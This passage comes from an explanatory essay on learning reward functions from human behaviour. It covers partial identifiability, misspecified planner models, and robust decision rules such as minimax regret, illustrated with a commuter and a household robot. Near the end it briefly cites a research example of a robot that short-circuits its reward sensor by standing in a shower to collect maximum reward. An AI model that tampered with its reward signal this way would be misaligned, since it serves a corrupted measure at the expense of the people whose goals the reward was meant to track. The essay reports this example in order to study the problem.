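| Boltzmann comparisons of stretches of behaviour of any length | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless previously impossible moves become possible |
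| Comparisons without noise | Not always | Not always | Not always |

### What comparisons can leave open

Boltzmann comparisons do well in the table partly because Skalse and colleagues let people compare segments of any length, even a single move against no move. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) assumes that both segments have the same length, which leaves more about the reward ambiguous.

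If an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal, adding 2 points to every step turns the penalty into a reward of 1. Two segments of equal length gain the same amount, so a person who judges them by total reward gives the same answers as before, with or without noise. But the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. They suspect it partly explains why researchers often force every task to last a fixed number of steps, which makes the added constant harmless.

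Comparisons without noise can also fail to identify the best action when outcomes depend on chance. In another example from the same paper, an agent can take a safe option worth zero or a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss, where a loss is worth −10 points. If a win is worth 11 points, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. In both cases, a person comparing the outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so the agent can't learn which option to choose by repeating the comparisons.

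The learner could instead ask the person to compare the gamble itself with the safe option. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between probability distributions over whole trajectories determine the reward function up to changes that don't affect the ranking of policies in that environment.

Knox and colleagues propose instead that people compare segments by regret, meaning how far each segment's actions fell short of the best ones available. If a win is worth 11 points, a person who judges this way prefers the gamble to the safe option even in a segment where the gamble lost, because taking it was the right decision. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always identify the optimal policies.

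Knox and colleagues also collected comparisons from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who judged segments of a delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted these judgments better than the usual model, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. It assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which Knox and colleagues concede is less true where people lack expertise. They also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. A learner that assumes the wrong one may misinterpret any comparison in which a risky decision turned out well by luck.

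Comparing single-step segments by total reward also leaves the discount factor unknown, because the segments contain no later rewards to discount. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known systems for fine-tuning language models use such segments. This doesn't matter if the task really ends after one step, but it does if the agent must weigh present rewards against later ones.

### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

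All these results assume that the observer has the right planner. Skalse also studies a learner whose model of behaviour differs from the one that generated the data. The learner looks for a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under its own model. It is robust to the mistake if every such reward function is equivalent to the true one.

A learner that assumes perfect behaviour isn't robust to any error in that behaviour, because it takes the observed actions to be exactly the optimal ones.

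The Boltzmann model is more robust to errors about how the person chooses. A learner that uses it still identifies the best policy if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, with almost any pattern of mistakes otherwise. But the learner recovers the ranking of all policies only if the model describes the person correctly apart from the value of β, which measures the person's reliability.

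Random slips are therefore much less dangerous than systematic mistakes, such as never noticing the motorway.

Errors about the environment's dynamics or the discount factor can do more damage. Skalse measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the dynamics or the discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. Skalse describes this as a very large distance, at which the two functions are almost unrelated. The result holds for all three standard models of behaviour: perfect choice, the Boltzmann model, and a variant in which people balance reward against keeping their behaviour random.

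Suppose the courier discounts at 0.95 and drives straight to the customer for 8 points, but the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9. It could infer that the first leg of the detour loses 90 points and the second gains 105. At 0.9 the detour would then be worth 4.5, which is less than 8 and so fits the courier's choice. At 0.95 it would be worth 9.75, and the courier should have taken it. An agent that plans with the same wrong discount factor will still copy the courier, because the error in the inferred rewards offsets the error in the discount factor. The errors may not cancel if the agent plans for anything else.

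Much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically rather than with a constant discount factor, so a learner that uses any of the standard models starts with a wrong assumption about discounting. Skalse and Abate show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that even when the learner models hyperbolic discounting correctly, behaviour generally can't identify the optimal policy. A more realistic model can therefore correct the error but leave the learner with a larger set of possible answers.

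Skalse also proves that no continuous model of behaviour, meaning one in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, is robust to every small disturbance in the observed policy. This result is less alarming than it sounds because the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent. With β = 1, someone who prefers A by 0.001 points picks it 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.975% of the time, so a tiny error can make the learner confuse them. This is the largest possible error on the scale, which doesn't account for the size of the rewards, but the person loses only 0.001 points. Skalse accepts that such reward functions are unlikely and suggests excluding them.

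These theorems describe what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Skalse cites experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. They also found that better models reduce these errors, which gives researchers a reason to keep improving their models.

### When the true reward is outside the set

If a wrong model of behaviour excludes the true reward function from the identified set, Lazzati and Metelli's bound on lost performance no longer holds, and the agent may have no way to tell.

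For the driver who never noticed the motorway, *v* and *f* are both zero. Every reward function with *v* + *f* ≥ 15 ranks the coast at least as high as the motorway. If these are the only two roads, the coast has a worst-case loss of zero over these reward functions, and the assistant can recommend it with apparent certainty, while the driver loses 15 points every morning. The set of reward functions isn't empty and fits the log perfectly, so the assistant has no sign of its mistake.

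If the assistant stops assuming that the driver knows both roads, its conclusions become more credible, in line with Manski's law of decreasing credibility, but the worst-case loss on the coast road rises from zero to 15.

The loss may be smaller when the set only narrowly misses the true reward. Suppose some member of the set gives every option's return to within *e* points. The agent may then overrate the option it chooses by *e* and underrate the best one by *e*, so its true loss exceeds the worst case across the set by at most 2*e*. For the driver, the closest member is *v* = 7.5 and *f* = 7.5, which is off by 7.5 points on each road. The worst-case loss across the set is 0, so the bound is 0 + 2 × 7.5 = 15, exactly what the driver loses.

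To use this bound, a designer needs to know how large *e* could be. A cap on the size of rewards would limit *e* when the discount factor is slightly wrong. When the error comes from a person's systematic mistakes, the designer would need to know how far the assumed planner is from the real one, which behaviour alone can't establish.

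## Rules for choosing when the candidate rewards disagree

Even if the identified set contains the true reward function, the agent must still choose one action. Around 1950, decision theorists developed rules for choosing under ambiguity, as when a firm may face a boom or a recession. The same rules apply to uncertain values if each candidate reward function is treated as a state of the world.

### Four rules for one spare room

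Suppose a household robot is looking after a flat while the owner is away, and one room is full of old boxes. The robot can wait, tidy the boxes or clear them out. The owner's past behaviour fits three reward functions, which give the options these values:

| Option | Owner wants space | Owner wants order | Owner treasures the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy | 8 | 6 | −1 |
| Clear out | 20 | 7 | −13 |

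Maximin compares the options by their lowest values, which are 0 for waiting, −1 for tidying and −13 for clearing out. Under this rule the robot waits.

Minimax regret first calculates each option's regret, which is how much less it is worth than the best option under the same candidate reward. If the owner wants space, clearing out is worth 20 points and tidying 8, so tidying has a regret of 12.

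| Option | Owner wants space | Owner wants order | Owner treasures the boxes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 | 7 | 0 | 20 |
| Tidy | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Clear out | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |

Tidying has the smallest maximum regret, so the robot tidies. Tidying isn't the best option under any of the three candidates, so a robot that trusted a single candidate would never tidy. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, credit maximin to Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Leonard Savage.

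Averaging gives each candidate reward a weight and picks the option with the highest weighted sum. With equal weights, clearing out averages 4.67 points, tidying 4.33 and waiting 0, so the robot clears out the room.

A unanimity rule lets the robot act only if the action beats waiting under every candidate reward. Tidying and clearing out are both worse than waiting if the owner treasures the boxes, so the robot waits. Tidying is worse by only one point in that case, and it gains 8 and 6 under the other candidates. Adding candidates can make the test harder to pass but never easier.

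Economists use a similar idea to describe people who can't decide between options. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) analyses a model in which a person has several utility functions and prefers one option to another only if all of them rank it higher. This leaves some pairs of options unranked, so the robot needs a rule for those cases. Here it waits, which makes sense only if waiting is safe.

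The robot could also choose at random, much as the health authority split its patients between two treatments. If it tidies with probability 13/24 and clears out with probability 11/24, its expected regret is at most 6.5, about half the regret of tidying for certain. But there is only one room, so an owner who treasures the boxes would have a 46% chance of losing them. The rest of this section assumes that the robot must pick one option outright.

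### Zero points and scales

Adding 15 points to every option in the column for an owner who treasures the boxes makes waiting worth 15, tidying 14 and clearing out 2. This owner still ranks the options in the same order, with the same gaps between them, so the regrets stay the same. But across the three candidates, the lowest values are now 0 for waiting, 6 for tidying and 2 for clearing out, so under maximin the robot tidies.

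TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) list "bonus invariance" as an axiom for such rules. Under this axiom, which maximin violates, a bonus or penalty that arrives whatever one chooses should not affect the choice.

Multiplying all the values in one column by the same positive number doesn't change that owner's preferences either, but it does change the regrets. If we halve the original values for an owner who treasures the boxes, the largest regret from clearing out falls from 13 to 6.5, and clearing out becomes the minimax regret choice. Cutting the values by 8% would have been enough to change the choice.

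The algebra shows why. Suppose we replace a candidate's values R(*x*) with *a*R(*x*) + *b*, where *a* is positive. If *x*\* is the best option under that candidate, the regret of *x* becomes

(*a*R(*x*\*) + *b*) − (*a*R(*x*) + *b*) = *a*(R(*x*\*) − R(*x*))

In regret, the shift *b* cancels but the scale *a* remains, so minimax regret needs a common scale across candidates. Maximin also needs a common zero point. In an average, *b* adds the same amount to every option, and *a* changes the candidate's weight. The unanimity rule needs neither a common scale nor a common zero point, because it only checks whether an option is better than waiting.

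| Rule | Original values | 15 added if the owner treasures the boxes | Those original values halved | Those original values doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Wait | Tidy | Wait | Wait |
| Minimax regret | Tidy | Tidy | Clear out | Tidy |
| Equal-weight average | Clear out | Clear out | Clear out | Tidy |
| Unanimity | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |

Maximin appears independent of scale in this table only because waiting is worth exactly zero under every candidate. If we add the 15 points and then multiply that column by four, the lowest value of clearing the room rises to 7, so the robot clears the room under maximin.

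Behaviour can't determine the zero point of a candidate reward, because potential shaping can shift all the returns under that candidate without changing what anyone does. If the identified set contains all these shifted copies, every option's worst case is unboundedly bad, so maximin can't rank them. Regret is unaffected by these shifts, but if the set also contains copies multiplied by every positive constant, worst-case regret is unbounded for any option that isn't best under all the candidates.

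A designer therefore has to choose a convention. One is to set the value of waiting to zero under every candidate, as in the original table. Under maximin, the robot then waits unless some option is better under every candidate, so it is as cautious as it would be under the unanimity rule.

To set the scale, the designer could stretch each candidate's values to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. Tidying would then score 0.40, 0.86 and 0.92, and maximin, minimax regret and equal-weight averaging would all select it. This agreement comes from the stretching, which assumes that the choice matters as much to an owner who wants order, for whom the options differ by at most 7 points, as to an owner who wants space, for whom they differ by up to 20. The designer could instead use a common unit, such as the commuter's minute of driving, but must then assume that a minute matters equally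 under every candidate.

Puppe and Schlag show what happens when the candidates' payoff ranges don't overlap. In their example, one option has payoffs of 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good state, while another has payoffs of 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second option. If payoffs in the bad state never exceed 1 and payoffs in the good state never fall below 10, the good state never affects maximin's choice. Similarly, if we subtracted 100 points from every option under the candidate in which the owner treasures the boxes, the other two candidates would no longer affect the robot's choice.

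In *Games Against Nature* (1951), Milnor compared such rules by the axioms they satisfy, and his axioms seemed to single out maximin. Puppe and Schlag point out that they do so only if the payoff ranges overlap across states. If the ranges don't overlap, a rule based only on payoffs in the good state satisfies the same axioms. They find a similar gap in the argument for minimax regret, even though regret depends only on payoff differences within a state.

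### When an unused option changes the choice

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the robot won't choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose the robot could also install shelves, worth −5 points if the owner wants space, 20 if the owner wants order and −2 if the owner treasures the boxes. The maximum regret from installing shelves is 25, so the robot won't do it. But the best result for an owner who wants order is now 20 points instead of 7, which raises that owner's regret from 1 to 14 for tidying and from 0 to 13 for clearing out. Clearing out now has the smallest maximum regret, at 13, so the robot switches to that.

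Decision theorists call this principle independence of irrelevant alternatives. Puppe and Schlag show that maximin satisfies it fully. Minimax regret satisfies a weaker version, in which adding an option doesn't change the ranking of the existing ones unless the new option is the only best one in some state. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of the principle as evidence that a person perceives ambiguity.

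A defender of minimax regret can reply that the shelves are relevant because they show how much an owner who wants order could lose. This is reasonable if the robot could actually install them. But then the designer can change the robot's choice just by listing more options.

### The case for averaging

Maximin and minimax regret depend on a few extreme entries in the table, while averaging uses every entry and weights it by how likely the designer thinks each candidate is. Suppose a good survey found that only 1% of owners treasure their boxes, with the rest evenly divided between space and order. Clearing out would average about 13.2 points and tidying 6.9. Over many households, a robot that always waited would give up a lot of value to protect the few owners who treasure their boxes.

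The usual reply is that the owner's behaviour doesn't supply the weights, just as the commuter's log didn't. The choice here depends heavily on them. If space and order are equally likely, averaging favours clearing out when the chance that the owner treasures the boxes is below about 35%, tidying when it is between 35% and 87.5%, and waiting when it is higher. Giving the three rewards equal weights puts this chance at 33%, just below the first threshold.

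The choice under equal weights also depends on how the designer divides up the candidates. Suppose we replace the owner who treasures the boxes with two candidates, one who treasures the photographs in them and one who treasures the letters, both with the same values as before. With four equal weights, tidying averages 3 points and clearing out averages 0.25, so the robot tidies. Duplicating a column doesn't change the choice under maximin or minimax regret.

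Someone who favours averaging can answer that the two new candidates should share the old one's weight. That is sensible, but the designer must then judge which candidates are really the same. Averaging is the better rule if the designer can defend such judgements, perhaps with data on other owners, but otherwise the average is precise only because the designer made up the weights.

### Minimising the largest loss

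Lazzati and Metelli assume no weights on the candidate rewards. For each way the agent might use the reward function, they define a loss L(R, *x*), which is how much the agent would lose by choosing *x* if R were the true reward function.

If the agent uses the reward to plan, *x* is a policy and the loss is its regret. If the agent only has to estimate how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, *x* is a number and the loss is the error in the estimate. The agent chooses the *x* with the smallest worst-case loss over the identified set 𝓡:

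I = min over *x* of max over R in 𝓡 of L(R, *x*)

Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining loss, I, the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. In the spare room example, I is 12, or 6.5 if the robot can use a lottery.

This measure is a matter of degree, whereas the test by Skalse and colleagues checks only whether all the candidates give the same answer. Suppose one of two candidates gives actions A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 0 points, and the other gives them 0.99, 1 and 0. The candidates disagree about the best action, so the ambiguity fails the test, but an agent that takes A loses at most 0.01 points.

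Lazzati and Metelli use this example with a general small gap instead of 0.01, and suggest that an equal mixture of A and B would be even better. That suggestion appears to be a slip, because the equal mixture would lose half a point under the first candidate. The best mixture takes B only about 1% of the time.

Stronger assumptions about how the feedback arose reduce the uninformativeness, but they may increase the error from misspecification, which the designer can't measure. Lazzati and Metelli therefore accept stronger assumptions only while they seem realistic.

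The framework also needs a common scale, since halving a reward function halves the regret under it. Lazzati and Metelli limit the reward at each step to between 0 and 1. If the feedback consists only of optimal behaviour or noiseless comparisons, any positive multiple of a candidate also fits, as long as it stays within the limit. The worst case for planning therefore comes from a candidate that is as large as the limit allows. A designer who chose a different limit for some of the rewards could get a different policy.

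### A robust reward outside the set

Sometimes a system has to output a reward function instead of an action, perhaps because another program will do the planning. Lazzati and Metelli show that the safest reward function may not be in the identified set.

Suppose one candidate gives actions A, B and C values of 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. A program that plans with the first candidate takes A and loses a full point if the second is true, while one that plans with the second takes B and loses a full point if the first is true. If the system instead outputs a reward function that ranks C highest, the program takes C and loses 0.5 whichever candidate is true.

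Neither candidate makes C best, and no weighted average of them makes it the only best action. The system therefore gets the strongest guarantee from a reward function known to be false. Lazzati and Metelli say that, as far as they know, no earlier work on reward learning considered reward functions outside the candidate set.

If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance between reward functions, the robust choice can cut the worst-case loss by at most half compared with an arbitrary member of the candidate set.

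Choosing a suitable reward function from the candidate set can remove the loss in planning entirely. Suppose the set contains every reward function that makes an observed policy optimal. One of these is zero everywhere, so a program that plans with it might choose any policy, including one that earns nothing under the true reward. Planning with a reward function that makes the observed policy the only optimal one avoids any loss.

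### Estimating a preference from six pieces of feedback

No single algorithm can find the robust choice for every application. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much a person prefers one policy to another. Its input can include near-optimal demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories or whole policies. It finds the smallest and largest differences between the two policies' returns across the identified set and reports the midpoint, so the error is at most half the distance between them.

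Each type of feedback the algorithm accepts gives a linear or convex constraint, which makes both searches tractable. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation Rob-ReL needs grow only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and time steps. Their proof assumes that at least one reward function satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

A test of the algorithm used a simulated three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. A person called Alice values reaching a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm received six pieces of feedback consistent with these values and had to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39.

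The feedback was consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned an estimate of 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82, while an arbitrary candidate could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The estimate's actual error was 0.19. Because the range includes zero, the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice prefers. The researchers also gave the algorithm the exact policies and dynamics, so the experiment doesn't test how well it works with limited data.

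### When attitudes to risk are unknown

Each of the robot's actions had a known result. When results depend on chance, an adviser also needs to know how a person feels about risk. Economists represent this with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as receiving a sum of money.

In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage suppose that an adviser has only partial information about a person's utility function. For example, the adviser may know that the person prefers some gambles to others, or that the person is risk-averse. The adviser then considers every utility function that fits this information.

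This approach extends stochastic dominance, an older way to compare gambles. In its basic form, one gamble beats another only if everyone who prefers more money to less would choose the first. A second form considers only people who are also risk-averse. Information about one person's preferences rules out more utility functions, so the adviser can rank more gambles.

Armbruster and Delage give tractable versions of three problems. In the first, the adviser maximises the lowest expected utility across the set, which is maximin. In the second, the adviser can choose only a gamble that is at least as good as a benchmark under every utility function that fits. This is a stochastic dominance constraint, and it resembles the unanimity rule. In the third, the adviser maximises the lowest certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that the person would find as good as the gamble.

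Certainty equivalents avoid the difficulties with zero points and scales. Suppose a person must choose between a sure €30 and a gamble that pays €100 or nothing with equal chance. Their utility is either the amount of money or its square root.

| | Gamble | Sure €30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, if utility is the amount | 50 | 30 |
| Expected utility, if utility is the square root | 5 | 5.5 |
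| Certainty equivalent, if utility is the amount | €50 | €30 |
| Certainty equivalent, if utility is the square root | €25 | €30 |

Maximin on expected utility selects the sure €30, because its lowest value is 5.5 and the gamble's is 5. Multiplying the square-root utility by 10 doesn't change the person's preferences, but the lowest values become 50 for the gamble and 30 for the sure amount, so maximin now selects the gamble. The certainty equivalents stay the same, so the adviser who uses them recommends the sure €30 in both cases.

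This works because both utility functions assign value to money, so the adviser can express everything in euros. The household robot would need a similar common unit, such as the hours of work the owner would do to have the room cleared. It would also need to know how many hours that would be under each candidate reward, which the owner's past behaviour may not reveal.

### Planning over many steps

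A robot usually makes a series of choices, each affecting the next. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to MDPs whose dynamics are known but whose rewards are uncertain. They mention that Savage suggested the rule but did not endorse it.

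If *r* lists the rewards and *f* lists the weights a policy gives them, the policy's expected return is *r* · *f*, the sum of their products. The problem is then

min over *f* of max over *r* and *g* of (*r* · *g* − *r* · *f*)

where *g* lists the weights for any other policy. Regan and Boutilier describe this as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an adversary answers with the reward function and rival policy that make the agent's choice look worst.

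An agent that uses maximin can often plan one step at a time, but this doesn't seem to work for minimax regret because the adversary could choose a different reward function at each step. For example, the owner could want space on Monday but want to keep the boxes on Tuesday. Regan and Boutilier therefore require a single reward function for all steps.

Their algorithm builds up a list of the adversary's answers. In the spare room, with lotteries allowed, it might proceed like this:

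1. The robot starts with clearing out. The adversary's best answer is an owner who treasures the boxes, for a regret of 13.
2. Against that answer alone, the robot does best to wait. The adversary now answers with an owner who wants space, for a regret of 20.
3. Against both answers, the robot does best with the lottery between tidying and clearing out. The adversary can't push the regret above 6.5, so the algorithm stops.

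The algorithm never had to add the owner who wants order. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, it also needed relatively few answers from the adversary, but finding each one could be slow because the adversary chooses a reward function and a policy together. They compute each answer with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and find that exact solutions are feasible only for small MDPs. Maximin requires just two linear programs, which are much faster to solve.

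Minimax regret seems worth the extra computation when that computation is feasible. In simulations where a user also answered questions to narrow the set of candidate rewards, minimax regret policies came much closer than maximin policies to the best return under the true reward.

### How hard minimax regret is to compute

Minimax regret is easy to compute when the list of candidate rewards is short and the dynamics are known. The designer finds the best possible return under each candidate, then solves one linear program with one constraint per candidate. But most identified sets are defined by inequalities and can have too many corners to list. Some of Regan and Boutilier's test problems had 10 states and 5 actions, with a separate range for each of the 50 rewards, which gives a set with 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a quadrillion.

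Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) presents a way to list the policies that are optimal under at least one reward function in the set, to make the problem more manageable. Computing a policy's regret requires comparing it only with these, but finding them all can itself take a long time.

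Uncertain dynamics can make the problem hard even when the list of environments is finite. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves this using 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true".

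The proof creates one environment for each condition. A policy chooses true or false for every variable, and earns 1 point in an environment if its choices satisfy that environment's condition. Each condition can be satisfied on its own, so the best return in every environment is 1. A policy therefore has zero regret in every environment only if its choices satisfy all the conditions. This means that a fast method for checking whether the minimax regret is zero would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

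These results concern the hardest cases, and approximations can do well on others. Regan and Boutilier drop the requirement that the adversary's choices be whole numbers, which leaves a linear program that is much easier to solve. On random MDPs, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. On a problem of dividing computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions, each computation took less than 3 seconds.

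However, the approximate search can miss the adversary's best answer, so the regret it finds may be lower than the true maximum. A designer who needs a guarantee still has to check the final policy with an exact search or a method that never underestimates the regret.

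## When behaviour rules out no reward function

Every set of candidate rewards so far depended on some assumption about the planner, for example that the driver had compared both roads. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without any such assumption, every possible reward function fits the behaviour under some planner. A cautious designer who preferred to assume nothing would therefore have to keep every reward function and rely on a robust rule to cope with the full set.

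### Any values can fit any behaviour

The observer knows how the environment works and knows the person's complete policy, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation. Rewards can take any value from −1 to 1, and any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner. A planner *p* and a reward function R explain a policy π if *p*(R) = π.

By the theorem, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function.

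A driver who hates the sea and loves motorways could still take the coast road every morning out of habit. Watching this driver on new roads wouldn't reveal these preferences, because habit could explain those choices too.

Assigning probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. To learn about R from behaviour, an observer needs to know how likely the behaviour is under each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ over *p* of P(π | R, *p*) · P(*p*)

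The last term is the probability of each planner, which the designer has to supply before seeing any data. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

### Three explanations for every action

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that fit any policy whatsoever. Applied to the driver at the junction, they look like this:

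| What the driver wants | Reward for the coast | Reward for the motorway | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do whatever they in fact do | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To do anything else | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes the coast whatever the rewards are |

These explanations make identical predictions, but an assistant that planned with their reward functions would behave differently under each. If the driver wants to do whatever they do, the assistant should send them along the coast forever and can never improve on their choices. If the driver wants to do anything other than what they do, it should send them to the motorway. If the driver wants nothing, it doesn't matter what the assistant suggests.

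Sensible explanations also have a mirror image. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so that −*p*(R) = *p*(−R). Then −*p*(−R) = *p*(R), so if somebody who loves the sea and plans fairly well would behave as the driver does, somebody who hates the sea and plans as badly as the first person plans well would behave the same way.

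A reversed reward doesn't always require such a perverse planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only four tens would beat it. That hand is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and thinks she probably will. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confidence has convinced her that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and under either one she chooses sensibly given what she believes about Bob's cards.

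Looking at how Alice decides might help show what she wants. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want Bob to win. But this works only if the observer knows what each part of the program represents. If Alice is human, the observer has to work out what her brain states represent.

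### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that giving simpler explanations more weight does not solve the problem here, even though the explanations in the table look contrived. This approach usually works against theorems of this kind, which learning theorists call "no free lunch" theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

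Suppose the shortest program for the driver's complete policy is a million bits long, and that joining two pieces of program or adding a simple instruction takes 100 bits. If a planner and a reward function explain the driver, applying the planner to the reward function gives a program for the policy that is 100 bits longer than the explanation. No explanation can therefore be shorter than 999,900 bits, because it would give a program for the policy shorter than a million bits. The explanation in which the driver wants nothing combines the program for the policy with a reward of zero, and is about 1,000,100 bits long. This is within 200 bits of the shortest possible explanation, and similar reasoning covers the other two.

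A sensible explanation also has to specify which of the driver's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to take a lot of extra information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake. Nobody has yet found a simple way to derive values from behaviour.

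If the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer. But Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is much longer. Their arguments mostly show that the sensible explanation is complex, and the policy is complex too. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might work out what the person wants and then plan imperfectly, in which case the sensible explanation could be about as short as any.

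Even then, its mirror image would be about as short, since a program needs no more code to pick the lowest number than to pick the highest. This part of the argument seems stronger to me because it doesn't depend on how complicated human biases are.

These comparisons depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0" and every alternative is enormously long. Switching languages changes an explanation's complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, which can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing the signs of both. They prove their results for such languages, but how short the expressions for these operations must be is still a matter of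 intuition.

The size of the constant matters because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a gap of 200 bits makes the longer explanation vastly less likely. In a review published by NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, a reviewer raised a related objection to the submitted version. If the constant is large, an enormous number of other explanations could be as simple as the three degenerate ones, so it means little that these are "among the simplest". The reviewer asked for an upper limit on the constant. The reviewer also thought at first that the claim about the sensible explanation's complexity lacked justification, but found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

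Other ways to measure simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the explanation in which the driver wants nothing, because that explanation runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner, and limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the reward of zero. Requiring the two to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but not a patchwork that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

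Another NIPS reviewer complained that the paper had no experiments with people, and argued that existing methods work well enough in practice even though they can't guarantee finding the true reward. The second point is fair for tasks such as imitating a skilled driver, but those methods already rely on an assumption about the planner.

### What robust choice guarantees on the full set

Maximin and minimax regret use no prior, so the dispute about simplicity doesn't affect them. Both rank actions by their worst case across the reward functions in the set, and without assumptions about the planner, that set contains every reward function.

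One member of the set gives a reward of −1 to every action in every state. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy then has a return of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, the lowest return possible. Every policy therefore has the same worst case, so maximin can't rank them. If the designer instead fixes the value of waiting at zero under every candidate, as in the spare-room example, maximin makes the robot wait no matter how the owner behaved.

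Minimax regret doesn't do much better. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed rewards may be wrong. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. If the sensor's errors could take any form, the robot can't tell whether it should stand in the shower or bake cakes. An unknown planner causes the same difficulty, because it can distort a person's values in any way before they show up in behaviour.

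Everitt and colleagues prove that in this situation every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible. Their proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, where rewards run from −1 to 1, the reverse of R is −R. Suppose that under R the best policy has a return of B, the worst has a return of W, and the agent's own policy has a return of V. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best, with a return of −W, and the agent's policy has a return of −V. The agent's regrets are then

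- under R: B − V
- under −R: −W − (−V) = V − W

The two regrets add up to B − W whatever the agent does, so at least one is half of B − W or more. B − W is also the largest regret any policy can have under R. Choosing the R that maximises B − W gives the bound.

Consider a single choice between two actions, with a reward of (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

| Agent's choice | Regret if the reward is (1, −1) | Regret if the reward is (−1, 1) | Largest regret |
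|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Action B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fair coin flip | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As with the health authority's two treatments, the best split makes the two regrets equal. Here the best split is a fair coin flip, with a regret of 1 out of a possible 2. Adding the rest of the reward functions doesn't change this, because the coin flip's regret is half the difference between the two rewards, and that difference is at most 2. An agent that can't randomise has a worst-case regret of 2.

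The guarantee gets weaker as the number of actions grows. With ten actions, any policy takes at least one of them no more than 10% of the time. If that action is worth 1 and the others are worth −1, the agent's regret is at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. No policy can therefore guarantee a regret below 1.8, and choosing uniformly at random guarantees that the regret is never higher.

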